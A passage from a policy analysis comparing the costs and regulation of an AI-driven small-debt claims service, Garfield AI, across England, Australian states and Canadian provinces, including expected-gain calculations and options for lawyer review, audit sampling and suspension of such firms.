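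In England, the two court fees for Taquidir's claim came to £800, or about A$1,500. With the £400 service added to local court fees, the total would be between about £480 and £630 in these four places, compared with about £1,200 in England, and most of that difference comes from court fees.

Taquidir's barrister would have been harder to arrange in Queensland. Parties in the Queensland Civil and Administrative Tribunal (QCAT) generally represent themselves, as LawRight's *Representation in QCAT* explains, though the tribunal can permit a lawyer if, for example, the other side has one or the case is complex. The president of QCAT (2026) reported support among its members for keeping this rule in a submission to a review of the tribunal's legislation. Several cases share each time slot, so a lawyer might charge for several hours to appear for 15 to 30 minutes.

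The rule that parties need permission to have a lawyer protects a claimant from facing a barrister alone, but some parties resist it. A case summary on Queensland Judgments describes a company that failed to get permission, appointed a lawyer under a power of attorney and then sought to appeal.

### When the claim is worth bringing

A simple formula shows whether a claim is worth its cost:

*Expected gain = (chance of winning × chance of collecting × debt) − costs not recovered*

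Suppose the freelancer has a 75% chance of winning and, if she wins, an 80% chance of collecting. That gives her a 60% chance of being paid, so in Queensland the first part of the formula is 60% of A$13,200, or A$7,920.

She can't recover the A$750 for the service. She also has a 40% chance of failing to collect and losing the A$405.60 filing fee, which costs her about A$162 on average. Her expected gain is therefore A$7,920 − A$912, or about A$7,010.

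Qld Business Property Lawyers' *QCAT can hear and determine debt recovery actions up to $25,000* advertises a conventional lawyer's written advice, claim and supporting submissions for A$1,500, or A$1,650 with tax. That fee reduces the expected gain by A$900, to about A$6,110. It is equivalent to about £875, far less than the £2,400 on Max Engel's English price list, though the two prices may not cover the same work.

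The table applies the same assumptions everywhere, including the Queensland price for lawyers (about C$1,620), which may be too low elsewhere. It includes trial fees but not the cost of delivering papers or any award towards legal fees.

| | Expected gain with £400 service | Expected gain with lawyer | Break-even debt with service | Break-even debt with lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales | A$7,100 | A$6,200 | A$1,370 | A$2,870 |
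| Queensland | A$7,010 | A$6,110 | A$1,360 | A$2,860 |
| Ontario | C$6,890 | C$6,010 | C$1,510 | C$2,980 |
| British Columbia | C$7,000 | C$6,120 | Below the court's minimum | Below the court's minimum |

The Queensland break-even figures use the lower filing fee of A$164.30, which applies to debts between A$1,000 and A$10,000. For a freelancer there who is owed A$2,000, suing is worthwhile with the cheap service but not with the lawyer. For a debt of A$13,200, it is worthwhile with either.

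If the chance of being paid falls from 60% to 30%, the break-even debt in Queensland rises to about A$2,880 with the cheap service and A$5,880 with the lawyer. This widens the range of debts worth pursuing only with the service, but a A$13,200 claim is still worthwhile with either.

Ontario's costs rule can raise or lower the claimant's expected gain. The law firm Devry Law puts the usual limit on a costs award at 15% of the amount claimed, which is C$1,950 here. If the judge awarded her the full C$740 she had spent on the service whenever she won, her expected gain would rise by about C$440. If she had to pay the maximum award whenever she lost, it would fall by about C$490. It is unclear how an Ontario judge would treat an automated firm's fee.

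An average also doesn't show how much a Queensland freelancer could lose. She would risk about A$2,060 with the lawyer or about A$1,160 with the service, on top of a debt that was already hurting her business. Someone who has to pay rent next week may reasonably care more about that difference than about the expected gain.

### Doing it without a firm

The freelancer's cheapest option is to prepare the claim herself, which the comparison with a lawyer leaves out. Under the same assumptions, her expected gain in Queensland is about A$7,760 without paid help. To cover their prices, the service would have to raise her chance of being paid by about 5.5 percentage points and the lawyer by about 12.

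No public evidence shows whether Garfield improves a claimant's chances by that much. The service could still be worth buying for the time it saves, since A$750 is ten hours' work at A$75 an hour. It would also be worth buying if she would otherwise never file.

QLS Proctor said that Taquidir would probably have had to drop the claim without a firm like Garfield AI. A freelancer in Queensland is less likely to face that problem, because the tribunal there expects people to appear without lawyers. The tribunal sends debt disputes above A$1,500 to mediation before a hearing. Legal Aid Queensland's free guide, *Does someone owe you money*, explains how to fill in the form, including how to find the company number of the business being sued.

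British Columbia also offers free help through Smallclaimsbc.ca, which covers demand letters, court forms, evidence and enforcement. The province's Civil Resolution Tribunal takes most claims of up to C$5,000. The parties first negotiate online, then tribunal staff try to help them settle, and a tribunal member decides the case if they can't, according to Mondaq's *Changes To The British Columbia Small Claims Act*. Most of the debts for which a £400 service looks best on price therefore fall within a system that already provides some of the same help.

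Garfield's £7.50 letter before claim (about A$14) might still be useful for those debts. For an invoice of A$300, the letter would pay for itself if it raised the chance of payment by about five percentage points. A user can stop after the letter, so the break-even figures for a full trial overstate the cost of trying to collect.

### Where a cheap firm could add more

Free guides explain the procedure, but not how the rules apply to a freelancer's own contract. In Queensland, the terms of that contract can determine which form she needs. QCAT's minor debt procedure covers a sum the parties agreed in advance. If they never fixed the price of the work, the case belongs in a separate category for disputes between consumers and traders. QCAT's staff can't tell her which category is right.

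Taquidir's claim would have raised this question, because the two sides disagreed about a conversation in a bar. The choice also affects the defendant, who can't bring a counterclaim in a minor debt case but can file a separate application. In an appeal summarised by Queensland Judgments, the justices of the peace who decided the original case had let the buyer of a massage table recover money through a counterclaim that the rules did not permit.

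QLS Proctor (2026) reported in April that the Queensland Law Society wanted a limit of at least A$50,000 and clearer categories, blaming the present definitions for "unnecessary confusion". The society also opposed applying the full court rules to small claims, which it said would make them more complicated and expensive. A higher limit would bring in debts for which lawyers are already affordable. Simpler categories would remove one reason to pay for help. Queensland had completed its review of the tribunal's legislation by August 2026, so some of these rules may change.

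Free guidance also leaves claimants to do most of the work of collecting the money. QCAT can't enforce its own payment orders. In another submission to the review, QCAT (2026) explained that the winner must file the decision in a court and use that court's enforcement procedures. Some winners have been angry enough about this to threaten tribunal staff. Software that filed the decision and prepared the next application could help, but it couldn't make an insolvent debtor pay.

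Under the formula, if better enforcement raised the chance of collecting from 80% to 90%, the expected gain on the Queensland claim would rise by about A$1,020, more than the whole price of the service. Garfield's check on a company's solvency before the user sues might therefore be worth more to the claimant than a better-written claim.

British Columbia's Provincial Court is more promising for the full service than the province's online tribunal. The court's *Claims from $5,001 to $35,000* describes a settlement conference with a judge, orders to exchange documents and summaries of witnesses' evidence, and then a trial with questioning. Either party can also require mediation for a claim between C$10,000 and C$35,000. The winner can't recover a lawyer's fees, according to Clicklaw's *Small Claims Court Fees*, so she keeps any money she saves on preparation.

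Ontario's procedure also includes a compulsory settlement conference, and the judge can admit evidence more freely than in the higher court. Licensed paralegals already compete with lawyers in Ontario, so a paralegal's price may be the relevant comparison for a new firm.

New South Wales relies most heavily on written statements, so good drafting could make a large difference. But the state bans AI-written evidence. A person would have to draft the statements, so the A$750 price assumed above may be too low for a disputed claim.

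### How many debts go unpaid

In an American Arbitration Association podcast interview, Young said that survey estimates of the small debts left uncollected in England each year range from £6 billion to more than £23 billion. The highest estimate is nearly four times the lowest, which suggests that the surveys measure different things. Cheap claims also could not recover all of these debts, because some debtors have no money and others have a good reason not to pay.

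In Young's experience, neither explanation was usual. He had helped his brother-in-law, a plumber, with customers who expected a small business to give up. If that is common, a cheap and credible threat to sue could recover a lot of money without a trial.

There appears to be no equivalent figure for Australia or Canada, and scaling the English figure by population would be unreliable. Courts in the four places charge less than English courts, and two of the four send many small debts to tribunals designed for people without lawyers, so fewer creditors may give up. The take-up of Saskatchewan's limited licences is evidence of demand for cheaper legal help in Canada, but not of unpaid invoices. To find out how much a firm like Garfield would add, a regulator would need to ask small businesses how often they abandon a debt and whether cost was the reason.

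### What cheap claims do to defendants

The same low prices can make a bad claim profitable if the defendant doesn't reply. In Queensland, a claimant can ask for a decision by default if the defendant doesn't respond within 28 days. A defendant in British Columbia has only 14 days to reply to a Provincial Court claim.

Suppose an Ontario claimant demands C$2,000 that she is not owed and plans to drop the case if the defendant responds. She pays about C$110 for the letters and the claim form, C$108 to file and, if she hears nothing, C$94 to request default judgment. If half of defendants ignore the claim and 80% of those later pay the judgment, including her court fees, her expected gain is about C$615, even though she would lose at trial. If a lawyer charged C$1,620 for the letters and claim form instead, she would expect to lose about C$890.

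This example leaves out any costs she might owe after dropping the case, and it assumes that the firm doesn't notice the problem. A law firm is not allowed to knowingly file a baseless claim. But Garfield's software starts with one side's account, and a claimant who honestly misremembers a deal can produce the same result.

Defending a claim also costs money. Ontario charges C$77 to file a defence, more than a quarter of a C$300 claim, and British Columbia charges C$50 to dispute a claim above C$3,000. Defendants who hire a lawyer in British Columbia can't recover that expense even if they win. In Ontario, the court may award costs, which gives defendants some protection and may deter claimants.

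Ontario also charges frequent claimants more. Someone who has already filed ten claims at the same court office in a calendar year pays C$228 to file the next one and C$403 for a trial date. The higher fees discourage a single business from filing in bulk. They would have little effect on a platform with hundreds of customers who each sued once, because they depend on how many claims each customer has filed, not the platform's total.

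How the defendant receives the papers may matter more than the fees. Stonegate Legal quotes a Queensland rule that requires personal delivery of a minor debt claim. The New South Wales Local Court will post the papers for A$56. Personal delivery costs more and software can't do it, but it makes defendants less likely to first hear of the case after losing it. Filing a motion to set aside the judgment costs a New South Wales defendant A$114, or A$228 if the defendant is a company.

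More claims would also affect people already waiting for a hearing. Young argues that well-prepared papers save judges time, which is plausible when the alternative is a confused claim from someone without help. But the saving could disappear if low prices brought many more claims. QCAT's president said the tribunal was short of hearing rooms and that its electronic filing system had left adjudicators sorting through duplicated documents. In August, Frecklington announced that the state had since opened five hearing rooms and two mediation rooms (*Major upgrades delivered to boost QCAT capacity*, 2026).

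## The choices for a regulator facing a similar firm

A regulator in Australia or Canada could reasonably let a firm like Garfield AI start work if a named lawyer answers for it, a lawyer reads everything it files in disputed cases, and outsiders check a random sample of the rest. Trial wins and collected debts would not be enough to show that its documents are accurate. Utah and Arizona have already tried licensing new kinds of legal business, but their results are more useful for deciding how to supervise a company than for judging AI-drafted claims.

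### What happened in Utah and Arizona

Utah's Supreme Court opened a regulatory sandbox in August 2020. The sandbox could waive the bans on non-lawyers owning law firms and on unauthorised practice, so in principle software could have advised the public without a lawyer. *An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel, 2025) reports that the state had 51 authorised providers by January 2024, and that they had delivered 76,216 services. Clients had made 14 complaints, nine of them about a harm the sandbox monitored. Three audits found no substantial harm.

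Cornett and colleagues give the complaint rate as one in 4,011 services, but 14 complaints in 76,216 services is one in 5,444. Complaints were rare at either rate, though clients can only complain about mistakes they notice. If only one in 100 harmed clients complained, the nine complaints about harm would imply about 900 harmful services, or 1.2% of the total.

Utah's sandbox never tested anything like Garfield. Utah authorised one provider to work with little or no lawyer involvement, but it never launched. In a draft report included in the Utah Supreme Court's *Workgroup Meeting* (2026), a court working group counted three providers with software-based services, all of which involved lawyers to some extent. The group concluded that the sandbox was "ahead of its time" because it opened before capable language models reached the public.

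Utah later narrowed the scheme to favour services for Utah residents who struggle to get legal help. Only 11 providers remained by April 2025, according to LawNext's *Five Years After Reform, Stanford Study Offers Comprehensive Look at Legal Innovation* (2025). The sandbox may run until August 2027, according to the Utah State Bar's *Utah Legal Services Innovation Office* page.

Arizona has let non-lawyers own law firms since January 2021 but kept its ban on unauthorised practice. The number of licensed firms grew from 19 in 2022 to 136 in April 2025. All but two employed lawyers to provide legal services, and few used advanced AI. In 2024 the state granted 51 licences and refused none, according to the Arizona Supreme Court's *Annual Report of the Committee on Alternative Business Structures* (2025). That year the State Bar took disciplinary action against two of the firms and two of their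 compliance lawyers.

Researchers at Stanford Law School found very little evidence of consumer harm in either state. Reporters at the Arizona Republic newspaper then interviewed clients and read court records, and found much more. LawNext's *Arizona Republic Investigation Finds Consumer Harm, Loopholes and Conflicts of Interest* (2026) summarises their findings. Clients or authorities had accused more than a dozen licensees of harming clients or breaking consumer law, and some firms worked more like call centres, passing cases to other lawyers. Several members of the committee that advises on licences also earned money advising applicants.

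Natalie Knowlton, one of the Stanford researchers, replied that she had seen no data showing that these firms harm clients more often than ordinary law firms do. Her point is fair, and the two accounts are compatible because the Stanford team relied on published disciplinary orders in Arizona, and many clients' grievances never result in one.

Arizona tightened its rules in March 2026. Firms must now provide legal services themselves and do at least some work for people in Arizona, according to Bloomberg Law's *Arizona ABS Law Firms Face New Limits on Out-of-State Business* (2026). The Arizona Supreme Court also refused to renew one firm's licence (*Administrative Order No. 2026-19*, 2026). Illinois has banned fee sharing with firms of this kind from other states, according to Law360's *Ill. Gov. Signs Bill Restricting PE Role In Legal Industry*.

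The Arizona results matter most to Canadian provinces considering outside ownership, since Australia already allows it. They show the risk of licensing firms that find most of their customers elsewhere. They are less relevant to small debts, because about half of Arizona's firms planned to do some personal injury or contingency-fee work, where a single client can be worth thousands of dollars in fees. A firm that sells cheap letters has more reason to cut the time it spends on each one. Ownership reform alone may not help clients much. A second Utah working group found too little evidence of a direct effect on access to justice, according to the Utah Supreme Court's *Rule 5.4 Meeting Minutes* (2026).

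### Licence, sandbox or unlicensed tool

| Route | Main advantage | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary licence | Professional duties, insurance and discipline apply from the first day | The regulator may learn nothing about the software until someone complains |
| Sandbox | The regulator can set conditions and collect data before deciding on wider approval | It has too few staff to check the firm, or changes the rules so often that firms leave |
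| Unlicensed self-service tool | It is cheap and quick, with no vetting | Users bear the cost of mistakes, and nobody with legal training reads the documents |

An ordinary licence is the natural route in Australia, where a company with a qualified lawyer in charge only has to give notice. The regulator there mainly has to decide whether to attach conditions to that lawyer's practising certificate. In Canada, a firm with outside investors would need to operate in a regulatory sandbox.

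A sandbox depends on its staff. For most of its existence, Utah's had two full-time employees and a volunteer board that met monthly, with no technology experts. The state's separate AI office has five employees, at least one with expertise in machine learning, to oversee three companies. That office gives each company a one-year agreement that limits what the company may do and requires it to report, according to the Utah Supreme Court's *Full Committee Meeting* (2026). A law society that expected one or two applications could copy this arrangement by hiring outside experts for each.

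The Utah working group now favours the unlicensed route. It proposed exempting technology-based legal tools from the ban on unauthorised practice if they warn users that they are not lawyers, that they can make mistakes and that what users tell them is not confidential. Texas exempts legal software that carries a clear disclaimer. Colorado has promised not to prosecute providers during a three-year pilot if they meet conditions including supervision or quality checks by a lawyer. New York is considering a ban on legal advice from chatbots.

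The argument for exemption is that people already ask chatbots for legal help, and regulators seldom prosecute anyone for it. A warning at least tells users what they are getting. But it doesn't improve the claim form, and the lack of confidentiality it discloses is a serious disadvantage in a lawsuit. A freelancer might type that she isn't sure what the client agreed to, and the client's lawyers might then demand the conversation. American courts disagree about whether the lawyers are entitled to it.

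The unlicensed route is reasonable for reminders and simple forms, but a service that answers counterclaims should have a licence or a place in a regulatory sandbox.

### Which work to permit first

The narrowest permission would cover only letters. A wider one would add claims the debtor does not defend, and the widest would include disputed cases up to trial. Utah draws a similar boundary for its licensed paralegal practitioners, who may handle debt cases up to the small claims limit but work mainly with court-approved forms or documents consistent with them.

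Requiring the firm to stop acting once a defence is filed would leave clients without help when they most need it, even though the limit looks cautious. Taquidir would have had to answer the counterclaim herself. Undisputed cases also carry a risk, because the defendant may never have received the papers.

A regulator could begin by allowing the firm to handle letters and undisputed claims, provided it has proof of delivery before it asks for a default judgment. If the defendant filed a defence, a lawyer would have to take charge of the file, though the software could keep drafting. The regulator could relax the requirement for a lawyer for particular documents once it had evidence that the software drafted them accurately.

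### Who answers for errors

The SRA holds named solicitors responsible for everything Garfield produces. Arizona requires each firm to have a compliance lawyer, and in 2024 one of these lawyers received a reprimand over the duties to manage the firm and supervise non-lawyers. A named person whose career is at risk has a reason to insist on proper checks.

This fails if the lawyer has no control over the product, which was Datoo's worry about solicitors who act like a fuse. The licence could give the lawyer written authority to stop the system. It could also forbid the owners from overruling the lawyer's decision without telling the regulator.

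The law firm should be accountable too, since reprimanding one lawyer does not compensate clients or remove the profit from careless work. The regulator may have no power over an outside company that supplies the language model, but it can require the law firm to obtain advance notice of model changes and keep its own records of the model's output.

### Whether a lawyer reads every document

Young told Thomas that the human in the loop might soon be "more a risk factor than a benefit". Young has a point, because reviewers can change a correct figure to a wrong one or hold up a document until a deadline passes.

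A regulator can test Young's claim by comparing the errors a reviewer removes with those she adds. Suppose 1% of drafts contain a serious error and the reviewer catches half of them. She removes 50 errors per 10,000 documents, so she does net harm only if she adds more than 50. If the software improves until 0.1% of drafts contain a serious error and she still catches half, she does net harm if she adds more than five. Young's prediction could come true as the software improves.

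But Young also said that lawyers rarely change Garfield's drafts. If so, they cannot be introducing many errors. His experience is better evidence that review leads to few corrections for its cost than that it is dangerous.

The evidence on how well people check automated work is mixed. Psychologists call the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily "automation bias". At Pinsent Masons, a partner and a senior associate both approved a letter containing an invented rule, though neither knew AI had been involved. The supervisor in the Channel 4 test did notice that Garfield's claim lacked information, but she was comparing two versions side by side and knew her task was to judge them. These cases show that checking can fail or succeed, but they don't give the catch rate needed for the calculation. A regulator could measure it by requiring the firm to plant known errors in the drafts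 its lawyers review.

A lawyer owes duties to the court in every case, so a low error rate would not be enough. Young told the American Arbitration Association that Garfield's design had to account for the "Hamid obligation", his name for an English lawyer's duty to the court. A lawyer who alleges that a restaurant owner made a promise in a bar needs a proper basis for that allegation, and the accuracy of the firm's last thousand claims does not provide one.

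Rules that a lawyer wrote in advance may provide an assessment of the evidence in a claim over an unpaid invoice with a signed contract. They cannot do so in a claim that depends on a disputed conversation, because nobody can assess evidence before seeing it.

The regulator has three options:

- **Every document:** this fits the present guidance in Queensland and probably Ontario, but it may make the cheapest letters unprofitable and encourage hurried reading.
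- **A sample:** this keeps routine work cheap, but some clients will receive documents with errors that a lawyer would have caught.
- **No review:** this would be hard to reconcile with lawyers' existing duties in any of the places discussed here.

Where local rules allow it, the best combination is to read disputed cases in full and sample standard letters. Queensland's law society would have to change its guidance, or at least explain that testing a fixed template counts as checking each letter made from it.

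### What the software may not do

Bans on specific tasks, such as the ban on Garfield proposing case law and the New South Wales ban on AI-written witness statements, are easy to understand and test. But they can miss the same mistake in another form, such as an invented contract term.

Long lists of banned tasks also go out of date. The Utah working group declined to divide legal technology into permitted and prohibited activities because the tools were changing too quickly.

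A more durable restriction would apply to the result. The software could state a fact only if the firm could trace it to a document or to something the client said. It could quote a law only after retrieving the official text. It would need the client's informed approval to drop part of a claim, accept a settlement or admit a counterclaim. An inspector could use the firm's records to check each rule on real files. Tracing a statement to the client would not show whether it was true, but lawyers face the same problem.

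### What to report, and how much evidence is enough

Utah's experience shows why a regulator should settle the reporting rules before a firm takes its first client. The state published monthly reports, but their contents changed over time and some providers found the requirements unclear. The working group advised other regulators to design the data system from the start, with expert help.

Daniel Long told the American Arbitration Association that Garfield uses language models to detect when something has gone wrong for a user. A regulator should ask for the results of these checks but not rely on them alone.

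The firm should report how many claims users started, settled, won, lost and abandoned, and how many default judgments courts later set aside. These figures help show what happens to clients and defendants, but they do not measure accuracy. A debtor may pay an inflated claim to avoid trouble, a claimant with flawless papers may lose because the judge believes the other witness, and a good barrister can make up for a poor draft.

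Taquidir's trial provides very little statistical evidence of how often Garfield's users win. At 95% confidence, one win in one trial supports only a win rate above 5%, because users who won just 5% of their trials would still have a 5% chance of winning any one of them. Even that assumes the trial was chosen at random from all the firm's trials, but the firm publicised it because the client won.

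Checking documents is much more informative. If 1% of documents contained a serious error, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A clean sample of 300 therefore supports a serious error rate below about 1%. The general rule, known as the rule of three, is that after *n* clean results the upper limit on the error rate is about 3 ÷ *n* at 95% confidence.

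| Documents checked | Serious errors found | Highest plausible error rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

For these limits to hold, someone other than the firm should choose the documents at random, and the regulator should define a serious error before anyone reviews them. The errors must be independent of one another, so ten documents from one claim provide less evidence than ten from different claims. The software must also stay the same throughout.

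The calculation also assumes that the checkers catch every serious error. If they catch only half, a clean sample of 300 supports an error rate below about 2%, and the firm would need a clean sample of 600 to support a rate below about 1%.

Each type of document needs its own sample, since 300 correct reminders provide no evidence about witness statements. Disputed cases would provide only a small sample. On Young's estimate that debtors defend 2–5% of cases, Garfield's first 600 or so claims would include only 12 to 30 defended ones. Even if an auditor read all 30 and found no serious errors, the rate of serious errors in future cases could still be almost 10%. A regulator therefore could not have enough evidence after one year to let lawyers stop reading these files.

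A regulator must also decide what error rate to accept. At 1%, a firm that sends 10,000 documents a year would send about 100 with serious errors. Young recalled the standard of a reasonably competent human, which is sensible, but nobody can apply it without knowing how often human lawyers make the same mistakes. Knowlton's reply about Arizona raises the same difficulty.

The regulator could have auditors check ordinary firms' debt claims against the same list. The auditors would need to check about 1,140 documents from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 2% and 4%, at the usual 5% significance level. Several regulators could share the work.

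### Insurance and complaints

The regulator could require ordinary professional insurance, require more coverage than that, or let an uninsured firm trade if it warns its clients, as British Columbia's sandbox does. The last option suits a small experiment but not a company with thousands of users. If a faulty update made 500 users miss the deadline to sue for debts averaging $5,000, they could lose $2.5 million in total. Insurers often treat related claims as one and apply a single payment limit to them, so the regulator should check how the policy would treat many claims caused by the same fault.

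Clients also need someone to complain to. Sönke Lund told Thomas he doubted whether national complaints systems were ready for disputes "where no individual lawyer exercised judgement on the matter in question". He was discussing LawFairy, which applies fixed rules, but the concern is at least as strong for a firm that uses language models. An investigator would normally ask what the lawyer knew and why she gave that advice, but at such a firm it might be that no lawyer saw the file.

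The client could still have a remedy, because a law firm owes its client competent work and the named lawyer remains responsible to the regulator. The regulator could remove most of the doubt by judging each document as if that lawyer had written it. A client would then have to show that the document was inadequate and caused a loss, but not which person or line of code was at fault. The firm's records could make such a complaint easier to investigate than one about a forgotten phone call.

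Utah offers less. Its sandbox staff use complaints to monitor providers but do not help to resolve them. The Utah State Bar's *Sandbox Complaint Form* lists three kinds of harm, all to the provider's own customer: a wrong legal result, a failure to exercise legal rights through ignorance or bad advice, and the purchase of an unnecessary service. A person wrongly sued by someone using the software would not fit any of these, so a debt recovery scheme should also accept complaints from defendants.

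### When to suspend the firm

A firm should have to stop taking new work immediately in some cases, most clearly when it loses its insurance or its responsible lawyer, or hides a serious incident. Utah has a similar rule for its general business sandbox, which is separate from its legal one. The statute, as published by FindLaw, allows officials to remove a company immediately if it fails to report an incident or if they have evidence of significant harm to a consumer.

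The trigger for suspension should be more lenient when it is based on error rates. If the regulator checked 300 documents and suspended the firm after a single serious error, a firm with an error rate of only 0.2% would still have a 45% chance of suspension. With a trigger of three serious errors, that chance would fall to about 2%, while a firm with an error rate of 2% would still have a 94% chance. After one or two errors, the regulator could check a larger sample.

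Numerical triggers work only if someone collects the numbers. Arizona's chief justice, Ann Timmer, told the Republic, "It's unrealistic to think that we can monitor people all the time," LawNext reports. The regulator could make the firm pay for independent audits, as long as the regulator chose the auditor and the auditor did not also advise applicants.

A sudden shutdown could hurt the clients it was meant to protect, because court deadlines would keep running. Utah's general sandbox requires a company that stops early to report what it did to prevent harm to consumers, according to the Utah Code's *Record keeping and reporting requirements* (2024). A debt recovery firm should go further and arrange in advance for another law firm to take over its open cases. The regulator could then stop new claims on the day it found a problem, while lawyers finished the existing ones by hand.
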